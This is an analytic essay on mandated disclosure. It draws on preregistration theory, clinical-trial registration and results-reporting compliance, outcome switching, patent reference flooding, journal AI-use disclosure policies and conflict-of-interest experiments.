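Preregistration makes part of the search visible by recording the planned study before anyone knows the result. In *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, Felgenhauer (2021) considers a researcher who can also fake results and an editor who publishes any positive result. Without preregistration, the researcher can run as many experiments as he likes and show the editor only a positive one. With preregistration, he can run only one experiment and must either report its result truthfully or fake a positive one.

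In Felgenhauer's example, half of claims are true and each experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time. Running an experiment lowers the researcher's payoff by 0.15, and faking a result lowers it by 0.75, which could stand for the expected punishment. He gains 1 by publishing a true claim and 0.7 by publishing a false one, so he prefers to be right but wants to publish either way.

Without preregistration, he tries up to four times. After four failures, there is only a 0.4% chance that the claim is true, and he gives up. Faking would earn him about 0.70, which is less than it costs.

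With preregistration, he has to decide what to do after a single failure, when there is still a 20% chance that the claim is true. Publishing would earn him $0.2\times1 + 0.8\times0.7 = 0.76$ on average, slightly more than the cost of faking a result, so he fakes one. He could also have faked a result without preregistration, but running another honest experiment was a less costly way to get published.

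Publication quality in the model is the editor's average payoff, where she gains 1 from publishing a true claim and loses 1 from publishing a false one. The table compares this researcher with a more sincere one, who earns only 0.6 by publishing a false claim. It assumes 500 true claims and 500 false ones:

| Reward for a false claim | Preregistration | True claims published | False claims published | Publication quality |
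|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | 496 | 244 | 0.252 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 400 | 100 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | No | 499 | 295 | 0.204 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 500 | 500 | 0 |

With preregistration, the more sincere researcher runs one experiment and accepts the result, instead of running up to three. He then publishes fewer true claims, but far fewer false ones.

The fall from 0.204 to 0 applies to few kinds of researcher. With these costs, preregistration improves quality if the reward for a false claim is below about 0.69. If the reward is 0.75 or more, preregistration makes no difference, because the researcher publishes every claim under either rule. Only researchers whose reward is between those values start faking because of preregistration. If faking cost 0.80 instead of 0.75, no researchers would do so, and preregistration would never reduce quality.

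This suggests introducing preregistration together with measures that make faking harder. Felgenhauer expects the likelihood of replication studies to affect how hard faking is. He also recommends making it harder to run unregistered trials beforehand, since a researcher could use them to find out which study is worth registering.

The result also depends on researchers being less willing to fake evidence for a claim they think is false. Felgenhauer cites a laboratory experiment from *Preferences for Truth-Telling* by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) as evidence. Participants privately saw whether an outcome was good or bad and earned more if they reported a good one. They misreported bad outcomes more often when good ones were more likely. This partly supports the assumption, although the participants were lying about a private draw rather than fabricating data that others might try to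 reproduce.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ in what they make visible, as well as in what searching costs and whether the advisor can fake evidence:

| Model | What the receiver can see when the search is visible | Cost of search | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou | Which tests the advisor runs | None | Impossible |
| Herresthal | The tests and their results | None | Impossible |
| Whitmeyer and Zhang | How the advisor gathers evidence | Rises with precision | Impossible |
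| Felgenhauer | One registered study | Fixed cost per experiment | Possible at a cost |

In the drug example, the company with a 10% standard stops testing early because the regulator will see what it finds. Herresthal notes that the main result doesn't change if the regulator can see when a company with hidden results stops testing. The company can test until the deadline, let the regulator see that it did, and still report only proof of danger. A duty to disclose only the amount of testing would therefore preserve the benefit of secrecy in this case, while a registry that published every result would remove it. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, making visible only how the advisor gathers evidence is enough to stop him from gathering it, because he can then show that he hasn't looked.

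As with a duty to report findings, the advisor has more reason to search if the receiver refuses to act without evidence. But refusing isn't always enough. The dean gives no raise without evidence, yet she still learns less when she can see the tests, because the professor can choose a lenient one and show her that he stopped there. If she set the error rates herself and insisted on the strict test, he would lose that advantage. A regulator who prescribes a trial's design can limit a company's choice in the same way.

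The advisor might fake results, so the receiver has reason to check the underlying data as well as the plan. If she can do that easily, faking becomes riskier and preregistration is more likely to work as intended. If she can't, stopping the advisor from discarding an honest failure may lead him to invent a success.

In most of these cases, hidden search helps only a receiver who understands what the advisor does in secret. The regulator who would keep the drug anyway is an exception because she makes the same decision whether or not she thinks about the company's silence. But a dean who takes the lenient test at face value gives small raises only to bad research, and a reader who doesn't suspect the other nineteen tests remains 94% sure that the supplement works. Telling that reader about the tests lets her correct her belief, provided she knows that twenty attempts require a much stricter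 standard than one.

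## What happened when researchers had to register studies and report results?

Medical researchers now work under both a search duty and a findings duty, so their record can be used to test the models. The duties followed some notorious cases of selective reporting. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 for suppressing trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. A company could do this without saying anything false about the trials it published.

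### What the rules require

The rules require three things, and a researcher can do one without the others. If the researcher in the supplement trial, with its twenty measures of health, registers the trial, readers know that it exists and can ask what became of it. If he also records his primary outcome, the measure by which he will judge the supplement, readers can tell if he later switches to whichever of the twenty came out best. If he posts his results, readers can see them even when no journal publishes them. The first two steps fall under a search duty and the third under a findings duty.

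A 1997 US law created the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious diseases. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register trials in advance to publish them in its members' journals.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 added a duty to post trial results. According to Gottfried (2026), in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, the duty covers most trials of FDA-regulated products, such as medicines and medical devices, that have a link to the United States. It excludes phase 1 trials, which are early tests of a drug in people, and small feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor, the person or organisation in charge of the trial, generally has a year from the last measurement of the primary outcome to post tables showing who took part, the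 results for the primary and secondary outcomes, and what adverse events occurred.

The European Commission similarly requires results within 12 months of completion for every trial on the EU Clinical Trials Register, with a final compliance date of 21 December 2016 (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018, *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*).

### Heart trials before and after registration

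*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials published before and after registration became routine. It covered 55 trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, each funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones had.

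One explanation is that earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and then emphasize whichever showed a benefit. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a primary outcome. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, about half of these later trials could have looked successful, much like the earlier ones.

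Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. Newer drugs might have been compared with other treatments more often, but 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Researchers might have left failed trials unpublished, but they publish nearly all trials of this size, and omitting failures would have made the later results look better.

Even so, Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish cause. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute also became more involved in running its trials.

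Their list of trials suggests that the outcomes measured also changed. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged the treatment by something like blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with only 4 of the 25 later ones. This can't explain the whole fall in the share of trials finding a benefit, because that share also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 earlier ones to 1 of 21 later ones.

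The list also shows that 12 of the 25 later trials had received funding before 1997, when the registry didn't yet exist. Their researchers can't have registered an outcome there before they started, although they may have done so before they saw the results. Registering then could still have constrained them, but less than the word "preregistered" suggests.

An 8% success rate is low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 such trials, and 33 of them (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Something particular to these heart trials may therefore have contributed to the fall.

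### Outcomes that change on the way to the journal

Registering an outcome doesn't guarantee that it will appear in the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in a protocol (a detailed trial plan) dated before the trial began. If they couldn't find such a protocol, they used the registry entry. They counted an openly declared change as correct reporting, because there are often good reasons to change an outcome.

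Of the 67 trials, 58 fell short of this standard. The articles correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of planned secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial on average, without telling readers that these weren't planned.

The COMPare team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, setting out the discrepancies without commenting on motives. The journals published 23 of the letters.

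| Journal | Trials checked | Protocol from before the trial available | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 31% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 72% | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 70% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 47% | 0 of 20 |

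The two journals with the best record on primary outcomes were also the two where a protocol was most often available. Authors may stick to a plan more closely when readers can look it up, but five journals are too few to establish this, and two of the five contributed only eight trials combined. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also did much worse on secondary outcomes than on primary ones.

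All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guidelines, under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any changes. But editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* told Goldacre and colleagues that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. Reporting every outcome is difficult in practice because the average trial had planned 12 secondary outcomes, but a sentence saying that some results appear elsewhere would take up little room.

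COMPare has no comparison group from before registration, so it can't show whether switching used to be worse. It also doesn't show how often a switch changed a trial's conclusion, but Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of whether switching affected statistical significance. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

The registry made outcome switching detectable, but someone still had to compare each paper with the trial's plan. Checking a trial took the COMPare team between one and seven hours, which a doctor reading the article can't be expected to spend. An editor can check for a registration number in a minute and reject a paper that lacks one. Comparing a dozen outcomes with a plan takes far longer, and an editor who finds a problem has to argue with the authors about it.

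### How detailed does the plan have to be?

Economists also register their experiments, but a registration can be vague. Suppose a researcher registers a study of whether cash grants improve "household welfare". He could later measure this by income, savings, diet or school attendance, a month or a year after the grant, and with or without the households that moved away. A pre-analysis plan would settle these choices before he saw the data.

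In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. When p-hacking is common, published results tend to bunch just past the threshold for significance. They examined randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. In the working-paper version, the sample was 15,992 test statistics from articles published between 2018 and 2021.

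Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference in p-hacking between preregistered studies and the rest, but preregistered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less of it. They explain that many registrations have no plan or leave out the detail that would constrain the researcher. Such a registration satisfies a requirement to register but leaves the researcher free to choose the analysis later.

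The comparison doesn't prove that writing a plan makes researchers more honest, because careful researchers may be more likely to write one and might have p-hacked less even without a plan. The sample also contains only articles that leading journals accepted, so it can't show what happened to registered studies that were never published.

Registered Reports go further by having a journal judge the plan. Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data, reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

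The 96% is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists found. If every hypothesis were true and each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 80% of studies would support their hypothesis. If each study also had a 5% chance of a false positive, the 44% is about what we would expect when half of the hypotheses are true:

$$0.52\times0.80 + 0.48\times0.05 \approx 0.44.$$

Some of the gap may come from what researchers choose to study in Registered Reports. Many repeat earlier experiments, often because someone doubts the original result, and researchers may send their safest ideas to ordinary journals. The format also combines a detailed plan, an outside check and a promise to publish, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

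Felgenhauer's model predicted that preregistration could push some researchers to fake a positive result. A promise to publish, which registration alone doesn't provide, leaves researchers with much less to gain from faking, because their papers will appear whatever the result.

### Getting the results posted

The 2007 American law did not make fully clear which trials had to report results until new regulations, known as the Final Rule, settled the question in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, made what they believe is the first full assessment of compliance with these regulations.

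The whole registry contained 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of these trials and late for another 23%, leaving 1,523 trials with no results. Many sponsors were only a little late, since half of all the trials had results by 59 days after the deadline. But the share submitted on time had stopped improving in July 2018.

Reporting was worse before the Final Rule. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 13% of trials reported within a year and 38% reported at any time up to September 2013. Some of the apparent improvement since then comes from better counting, because their sample included trials that the law didn't cover. After reviewing a subset in detail, they estimated that 45% of the industry-funded trials had no duty to report.

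A comparison with British universities also suggests that the law had some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities* (2021) found no results on the American registry for about 90% of the roughly 1,600 trials that these universities had listed there. It counted only four missing results as breaches of American law, but left out older trials that a US court had brought under the law in February 2020. The comparison may exaggerate the law's effect, because British universities may have reported results elsewhere and universities tend to post fewer results than companies.

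Researchers sometimes report results elsewhere when they don't post them on the registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that finished measuring their primary outcomes between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted results on the registry for only 46% of the trials, but had reported results somewhere within five years for 81%. They had registered only 64% of the trials in advance, even though the journals' rule had long been in place.

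The FDA says that companies often fail to disclose negative results, but differences in compliance between sponsors suggest that results also go missing for other reasons. DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, at 31%. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest, probably because they have staff who know how to report results.

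TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, says in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) that deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where researchers have little career incentive to write up an unsuccessful trial. A reader who assumed that every missing result meant a failed trial would therefore sometimes be wrong. She can't tell concealment from an innocent omission. A duty to post results would help her more than sceptical inference can, if sponsors complied.

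### Would fines make the difference?

The law allows the FDA to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but the agency has hardly used its enforcement powers. It first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to comply before the agency can fine it. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices contained eight, the earliest from April 2021, and showed no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

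Formal notices seem to work on the sponsors that receive them. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* (2026) describes two cases. Acceleron Pharma had published trial results for an abandoned cancer drug behind a paywall, but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened to fine it. Ocugen posted the results of a failed trial of a dry-eye drug within the 30 days it was given. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines says that formal notices have been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. With so few cases, it is hard to know whether sponsors would still comply if the FDA sent hundreds of notices, but a credible threat of a fine may be enough.

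The FDA's own analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering more than 3,000 trials, and asked them to comply voluntarily. According to TranspariMED, this would have been the first time the FDA had contacted most of them about the duty to report.

TranspariMED blames the wording of the law for much of the delay. FDA staff have to search through a trial's files to decide whether the law covers it. The size of the problem is also uncertain. An independent tracker puts the share of missing results at 21.5%, lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial. The share also falls when sponsors report old trials late, so a lower figure doesn't mean that they have become more punctual.

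Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects the reminders to get hundreds of results reported, and says that similar messages from European regulators have repeatedly worked. He isn't neutral, since TranspariMED had suggested the approach to the FDA. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led a petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". Counting how many of the 3,000 trials have since gained results would give a rough first estimate of the effect, but some sponsors would have reported without a reminder. If the FDA had sent the messages to a random half of the sponsors first, comparing the two halves would have shown the effect.

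Journal editors can penalize an unregistered trial immediately by refusing to consider it, with no investigation or court case. The FDA can impose a far larger penalty, but it must first establish that the law covers the trial, send two notices and wait. DeVito and colleagues thought that poor compliance probably reflected the lack of enforcement. They proposed public audits of each sponsor in the meantime, which are possible because outsiders can see in the registry which trials have finished without posting results.

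### Did anyone run fewer trials?

The main economic objection to a findings duty was that advisors would avoid looking for evidence they might have to disclose. None of these studies can show whether that happened in medicine. Kaplan and Irvin started from records of government grants, COMPare from journal articles, and DeVito and colleagues from registry entries. A trial that a company decided not to run wouldn't appear in any of those sources.

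Any effect of the law on the number of trials would be easiest to see in trials of drugs already on sale, because companies can't avoid the trials they need for approval. Researchers could compare the number of these trials before and after the law took effect, using phase 1 trials, which are exempt, as a guide to what would have happened without it. The guide would be imperfect, because companies run phase 1 trials for different reasons and their research budgets change from year to year.

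Even if the number of trials had not fallen, that would be little evidence about the effect of a duty with real penalties. A company that doesn't expect a fine for hiding a bad result has little reason to avoid trials that might produce one.

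## When does required disclosure become a formality?

Outsiders can count the trials in a public registry whose sponsors have posted no results. It is harder to catch an advisor who discloses everything the law requires but still tells the receiver nothing useful. He can make the disclosure hard to understand, or bury the important fact among hundreds of others. In some fields the rule is a formality because nobody checks whether people obey it. Even proper disclosure sometimes leaves the receiver worse off.

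### Reports that are true but hard to read

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, ran a laboratory experiment in which senders could neither lie nor stay silent. In each round, a computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose how many numbers the report would contain, from one to twenty, and the computer filled it with random numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number from the report, without paper or a calculator. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed higher. The main sessions had 294 participants, who played 30 rounds in randomly assigned roles and learned the secret number after each round.

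Fifty-seven percent of reports contained more than five numbers, even though complexity should in theory unravel just as silence does, until every sender except those with a 1 has a reason to be clear.

| Secret number | Reports of 15 or more numbers | Reports of 5 or fewer | Receivers' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | 7.7 |
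| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

When a report had twenty numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and receivers' guesses averaged 4.1. About a tenth of receivers ran out of time, and the computer guessed at random for them. Excluding those cases cuts the average overestimate from 0.66 to 0.48.

Feedback helped receivers only a little. Their average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Senders were learning too. Those with a 1 lengthened their reports from 14.5 numbers to 16.0 on average, while those with a 10 cut theirs from 5.8 to 2.5. In extra sessions without feedback, receivers' errors on long reports were about as large as with it. In the same three economists' experiment on silence, by contrast, immediate and repeated feedback moved people towards the unravelling result.

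Most receivers knew that a complicated report was bad news. When asked afterwards what number typically lay behind the longest reports, they said 2.5 on average. The true figure was 3.6, and only 13% overestimated it, but their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. Of the 160 participants who also took an adding test, a third overestimated how well they had done. A receiver who hurriedly adds twenty numbers and gets 7 should suspect her arithmetic, because a sender with a 7 would probably have sent a simple report, but an overconfident receiver would guess 7 anyway.

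But receivers can guess too high even without biases. Jin and colleagues simulated receivers who made ordinary adding errors but reasoned correctly about those errors and about senders. For secret numbers from 1 to 3, the simulated receivers still guessed 0.71 too high, compared with 0.77 for the real receivers in the experiment. Nobody can guess below 1, so errors about the lowest numbers mostly push guesses up. Overconfidence matters more for numbers from 4 to 7, where the real receivers guessed slightly too high but the simulated ones guessed slightly too low.

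Warning furnace buyers that sellers complicate bad news probably wouldn't help much, since most of them may already know. A better remedy is to require a standard format. Jin and colleagues suggest that requiring simplicity can matter as much as requiring truth, and mention that American mortgage lenders have had to use standard forms for loan estimates and closing costs since 2015. A law can set a format for facts that legislators can identify in advance, but it is less useful for defects they never thought of.

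### What the buyer reads first

Even a perfectly clear document can mislead a rational reader who has to stop partway through. *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2021) models a product with two features, each of which has a 50% chance of being good. The buyer has time to read about only one, and she reads about whichever the seller makes easiest to find, even though she understands his strategy.

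Suppose a buyer is considering a $5,000 furnace. It is worth $10,000 to her if its heat exchanger and control board are both good, $2,000 if only one is, and nothing if neither is. Each part is independently as likely to be good as bad, and the seller shows her only one. A seller with one good part will show her that part, so when she sees a good part, the chance that the other is good too is only one in three. She therefore values the furnace at about $4,700 and doesn't buy it, even when both parts are good.

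If the law makes sellers put any bad part first, a buyer who reads about only one part can infer from the absence of a warning that both are good, and she buys exactly the furnaces she should. If it makes them disclose both parts with equal prominence, she reads about one at random, buys if it is good, and regrets half of her purchases because the other part is bad.

Now change the product to a pair of heaters, either of which can warm most of the house, so that one good heater is worth $8,000. By the model's formulas, the average gain per buyer is:

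| Rule | Furnace that needs both parts | Pair of heaters |
|---|---|---|
| Seller chooses what to show first | $0 | $2,750 |
| Seller must put bad features first | $1,250 | $1,500 |
| Seller must show both equally | $500 | $2,000 |
| (Buyer knows everything) | $1,250 | $2,750 |

For the heaters, the warning draws her attention to a fact that hardly matters, and she can no longer tell a pair with one dud from a pair with two. A well-meaning regulator can mislead her just as a seller can. Full disclosure comes second in both examples, so it is worse only than the rule that suits the product, although Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe it as inferior to either alternative. That is still a problem for a findings duty, because they think full disclosure is probably the most common rule in practice.

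The model relies on the buyer not knowing whether the seller has said anything about the part she didn't read. If she could see that he had skipped it, she would assume the missing information was unfavourable, and that would solve the problem. The regulator can also use the model to decide what a disclosure should put first, which is the single fact that would most often change the buyer's decision.

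### Too much to read

Applicants for American patents must tell the patent office about the prior art they know of, meaning earlier patents, articles and products that bear on whether their invention is new. This is a findings duty, so they don't have to search for more.

The penalties encourage patent applicants to send too much. If an applicant deliberately withholds an important reference, a court can later refuse to enforce the whole patent, while an applicant who sends 300 irrelevant references risks nothing comparable. Sending them may even help, because courts presume that a granted patent is valid, and its owner can argue that the examiner has already considered every reference submitted. In *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* (2011), a US appeals court made it harder to prove that an applicant had deceived the patent office, partly because fear of the penalty was leading applicants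 to send examiners too many marginal references.

Listing too many references could defeat the duty to disclose. Suppose that one reference would lead the examiner to reject the application, and she has time to read twenty. She is certain to find it if the applicant lists twenty references, but has only a 10% chance if he lists 200 and she reads them in random order.

Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013), in *Do applicant patent citations matter?*, followed more than a thousand applications to see how examiners used the references applicants sent. Examiners rarely used them to reject or narrow a patent, and relied almost entirely on references they had found themselves. The head of the examiners' union called the professors biased. In Managing IP's *Examiners' union criticises Lemley study*, he said they should have asked whether the examiners' own references were as good as the applicants'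 or better.

If patent applicants' lists of earlier inventions were redundant, examiners lost nothing by ignoring them. The disclosure duty's poor record also has a more favourable explanation. An applicant who knows about an earlier invention can word his claims to avoid it, so the reference may no longer defeat any of them by the time the examiner sees it. Before blaming the poor record on applicants who flood examiners with references, one would want to know whether examiners use references from short lists more often than references from long ones.

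Since 19 January 2025, the office has charged for long lists. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Establishes New Fees for More Than Fifty Cumulative IDS References*, a law firm's summary, gives the scale:

| References listed so far | Total fee |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 | None |
| 51 to 100 | $200 |
| 101 to 200 | $500 |
| More than 200 | $800 |

The count is cumulative over the life of the application, so an applicant can't avoid the fee by splitting the list. Another law firm, Finnegan, notes that small businesses get no discount, and that each list must come with a statement of whether a fee is due.

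These fees are small compared with losing a valuable patent, though not trivial next to the standard fees for filing, search and examination, which USPTO's *Setting and adjusting patent fees during fiscal year 2025* (2024) puts at $2,000 together. Going from 50 references to 51 costs $200, but the fee stops rising just where flooding gets serious, so an applicant can go from 201 references to 1,000 at no extra charge. The fee also treats all references alike, so the fifty-first costs $200 even if it is the only one that matters.

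The best way to counter flooding is to make applicants do some of the sorting. In 2006 the patent office proposed that applicants with long lists explain why each item was relevant, but it never adopted the rule. Applicants have good reason to dislike this duty, because an opponent can quote their explanations against them in court.

### Rules that nobody enforces

Many academic journals now require authors to say whether they used AI to write a paper. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI use. Almost all of these policies allowed AI but required disclosure. Only 27 journals banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure.

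They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, their statistical estimate of AI-written content was roughly 17%, about 40 times as high. Estimated AI use had grown just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

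About 70% of the journals had disclosure policies, and about two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in those journals. The comparison is rough because journals publish different numbers of papers, but it gives no sign that a policy made authors more likely to disclose.

The one-in-a-thousand figure probably overstates the failure, for several reasons:

- He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections. Many journals ask for a separate statement just before the references, and a few ask authors to disclose in a cover letter or through the submission system, where readers never see it.
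- They don't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some of the papers may be older than the rule.
- Their method estimates AI use across large groups of papers. It can't identify individual offenders, or separate a author who fixed his grammar from one who had AI write whole sections.

Even if the true rate were ten times as high, most authors who used AI would still have said nothing. He and Bu suggest that some don't know the rules or aren't sure how much use requires disclosure, while others fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) adds that readers may mark a paper down for using AI before they can tell how carefully the author checked the output. Disclosure therefore puts honest authors at a disadvantage, and staying silent carries little risk because no editor can prove that a particular paragraph came from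 a machine. This makes the duty much harder to enforce than trial registration, where an editor can ask for the registration number.

The best defence of these policies is that they are new. Nearly 800 more journals had adopted a disclosure rule by October 2025, publication takes months or longer, and disclosure was rising throughout the period. Compliance may follow once norms form. That seems possible to me for grammar checking, which few people mind admitting, but less likely for the uses readers would most want to know about.

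Disclosure can also become a formality when it is too vague. A line saying that the author "used AI to improve readability" satisfies most policies but gives the reader almost no idea which claims to check. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026), which cites these findings as evidence that disclosure policies have limited effect, includes a more useful statement. In it, Ashton names the models and says that they helped to draft sections, develop the analytical framework and simulate peer review, and that she downloaded the primary sources herself. Readers can't verify any of this, but they learn where the models might have introduced mistakes.

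### Admitting a conflict of interest

In the cases so far, the receiver never really got the information. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied what happens when she does. People estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each had an advisor who could examine the jar up close. Some advisors earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Some estimators learned how their advisor was paid.

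| Advisor's pay | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, disclosed | about $16 | about $14 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict. But disclosure also led advisors to add about $4 to their advice, and the extra discount didn't make up for it. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and their advisors earned more.

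Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An advisor who expects the receiver to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel that he has done his duty by warning her, and that what follows is her responsibility. A receiver who understood the first, strategic motive could discount the advice further. The second is harder to correct for, because she would have to guess how free her advisor feels to give biased advice.

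In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could seem to accuse the advisor of dishonesty. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. It is therefore likely to be strong when a furnace salesman discloses his own commission at a customer's kitchen table and the customer has to decide in front of him.

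The perverse effect doesn't always appear. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports an experiment with the result given in its title. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisors could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, mandatory disclosure led many to decline it so that they would have nothing to disclose, which made their advice less biased.

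This last result is the best reply to the objection that disclosure falsely reassures people, and it suggests that a duty to disclose can work when the advisor is able to give up the commission. If he can't, the duty leaves his incentives in place and the receiver has to correct for them, which she does badly. None of these experiments tests disclosure of the evidence itself. The coin estimators would surely have done better with a close-up photograph of the jar than with a statement about their advisor's pay.

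### Should lawmakers stop requiring disclosure?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, argue that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should mostly abandon it. For disclosure to work, the lawmaker must choose the right facts, the firm must present them properly, and the consumer must notice, read and understand them, then apply them to a choice she may make once in ten years. If each of these six steps succeeds 70% of the time, which is a generous assumption, disclosure works only 12% of the time.

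They also think that the problem gets worse with each new rule. A lawmaker who requires one more page considers only that page, but the consumer receives it on top of all the pages that other lawmakers have required. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure rules because they cost the government little and are hard to oppose. Simpler wording won't solve the problem, they think, because many of the choices are themselves complicated. Disclosure documents have grown longer. Jin and colleagues note that the average annual report of an American public company went from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013.

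A common reply is that consumers don't need to read disclosures as long as somebody does, and it is a strong one where experts have a reason to read and a way to pass on what they learn. Analysts read annual reports, journalists read safety records, and the COMPare team read trial protocols that no patient would open. But patent examiners are experts whose job is to read, and they apparently make little use of what applicants send them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the sellers of complex financial products had supposedly disclosed the risks to rating agencies. Jin and colleagues also mention a model by Perez-Richet and Prady in which even good firms complicate what they send to a certifier, because that can lead it to lower its standard.

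Experts may also choose not to read a disclosure. Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, studied a game in which players gain by matching what others do, much as a trader gains by predicting other traders. Players who could understand a disclosure were less likely to analyse it when they thought others wouldn't understand it. This shouldn't affect a consumer magazine that tests furnaces, because it doesn't gain by matching what others do.

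Another reply is that a simple grade can succeed where a document fails. The best-known example is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display since 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% after grading began. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result didn't hold up with better data. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California just before grading began, and illness fell just as much in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

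So the favourite example of a disclosure that saved people from harm may not show that it did. The *Complex Disclosure* experiment still gives good reason to think that grades are easier to use than inspection reports. But a grade covers only what the grader measures. Jin and colleagues cite Lu's 2012 study of nursing homes as a sign that firms may shift effort towards what they must report and neglect the rest.

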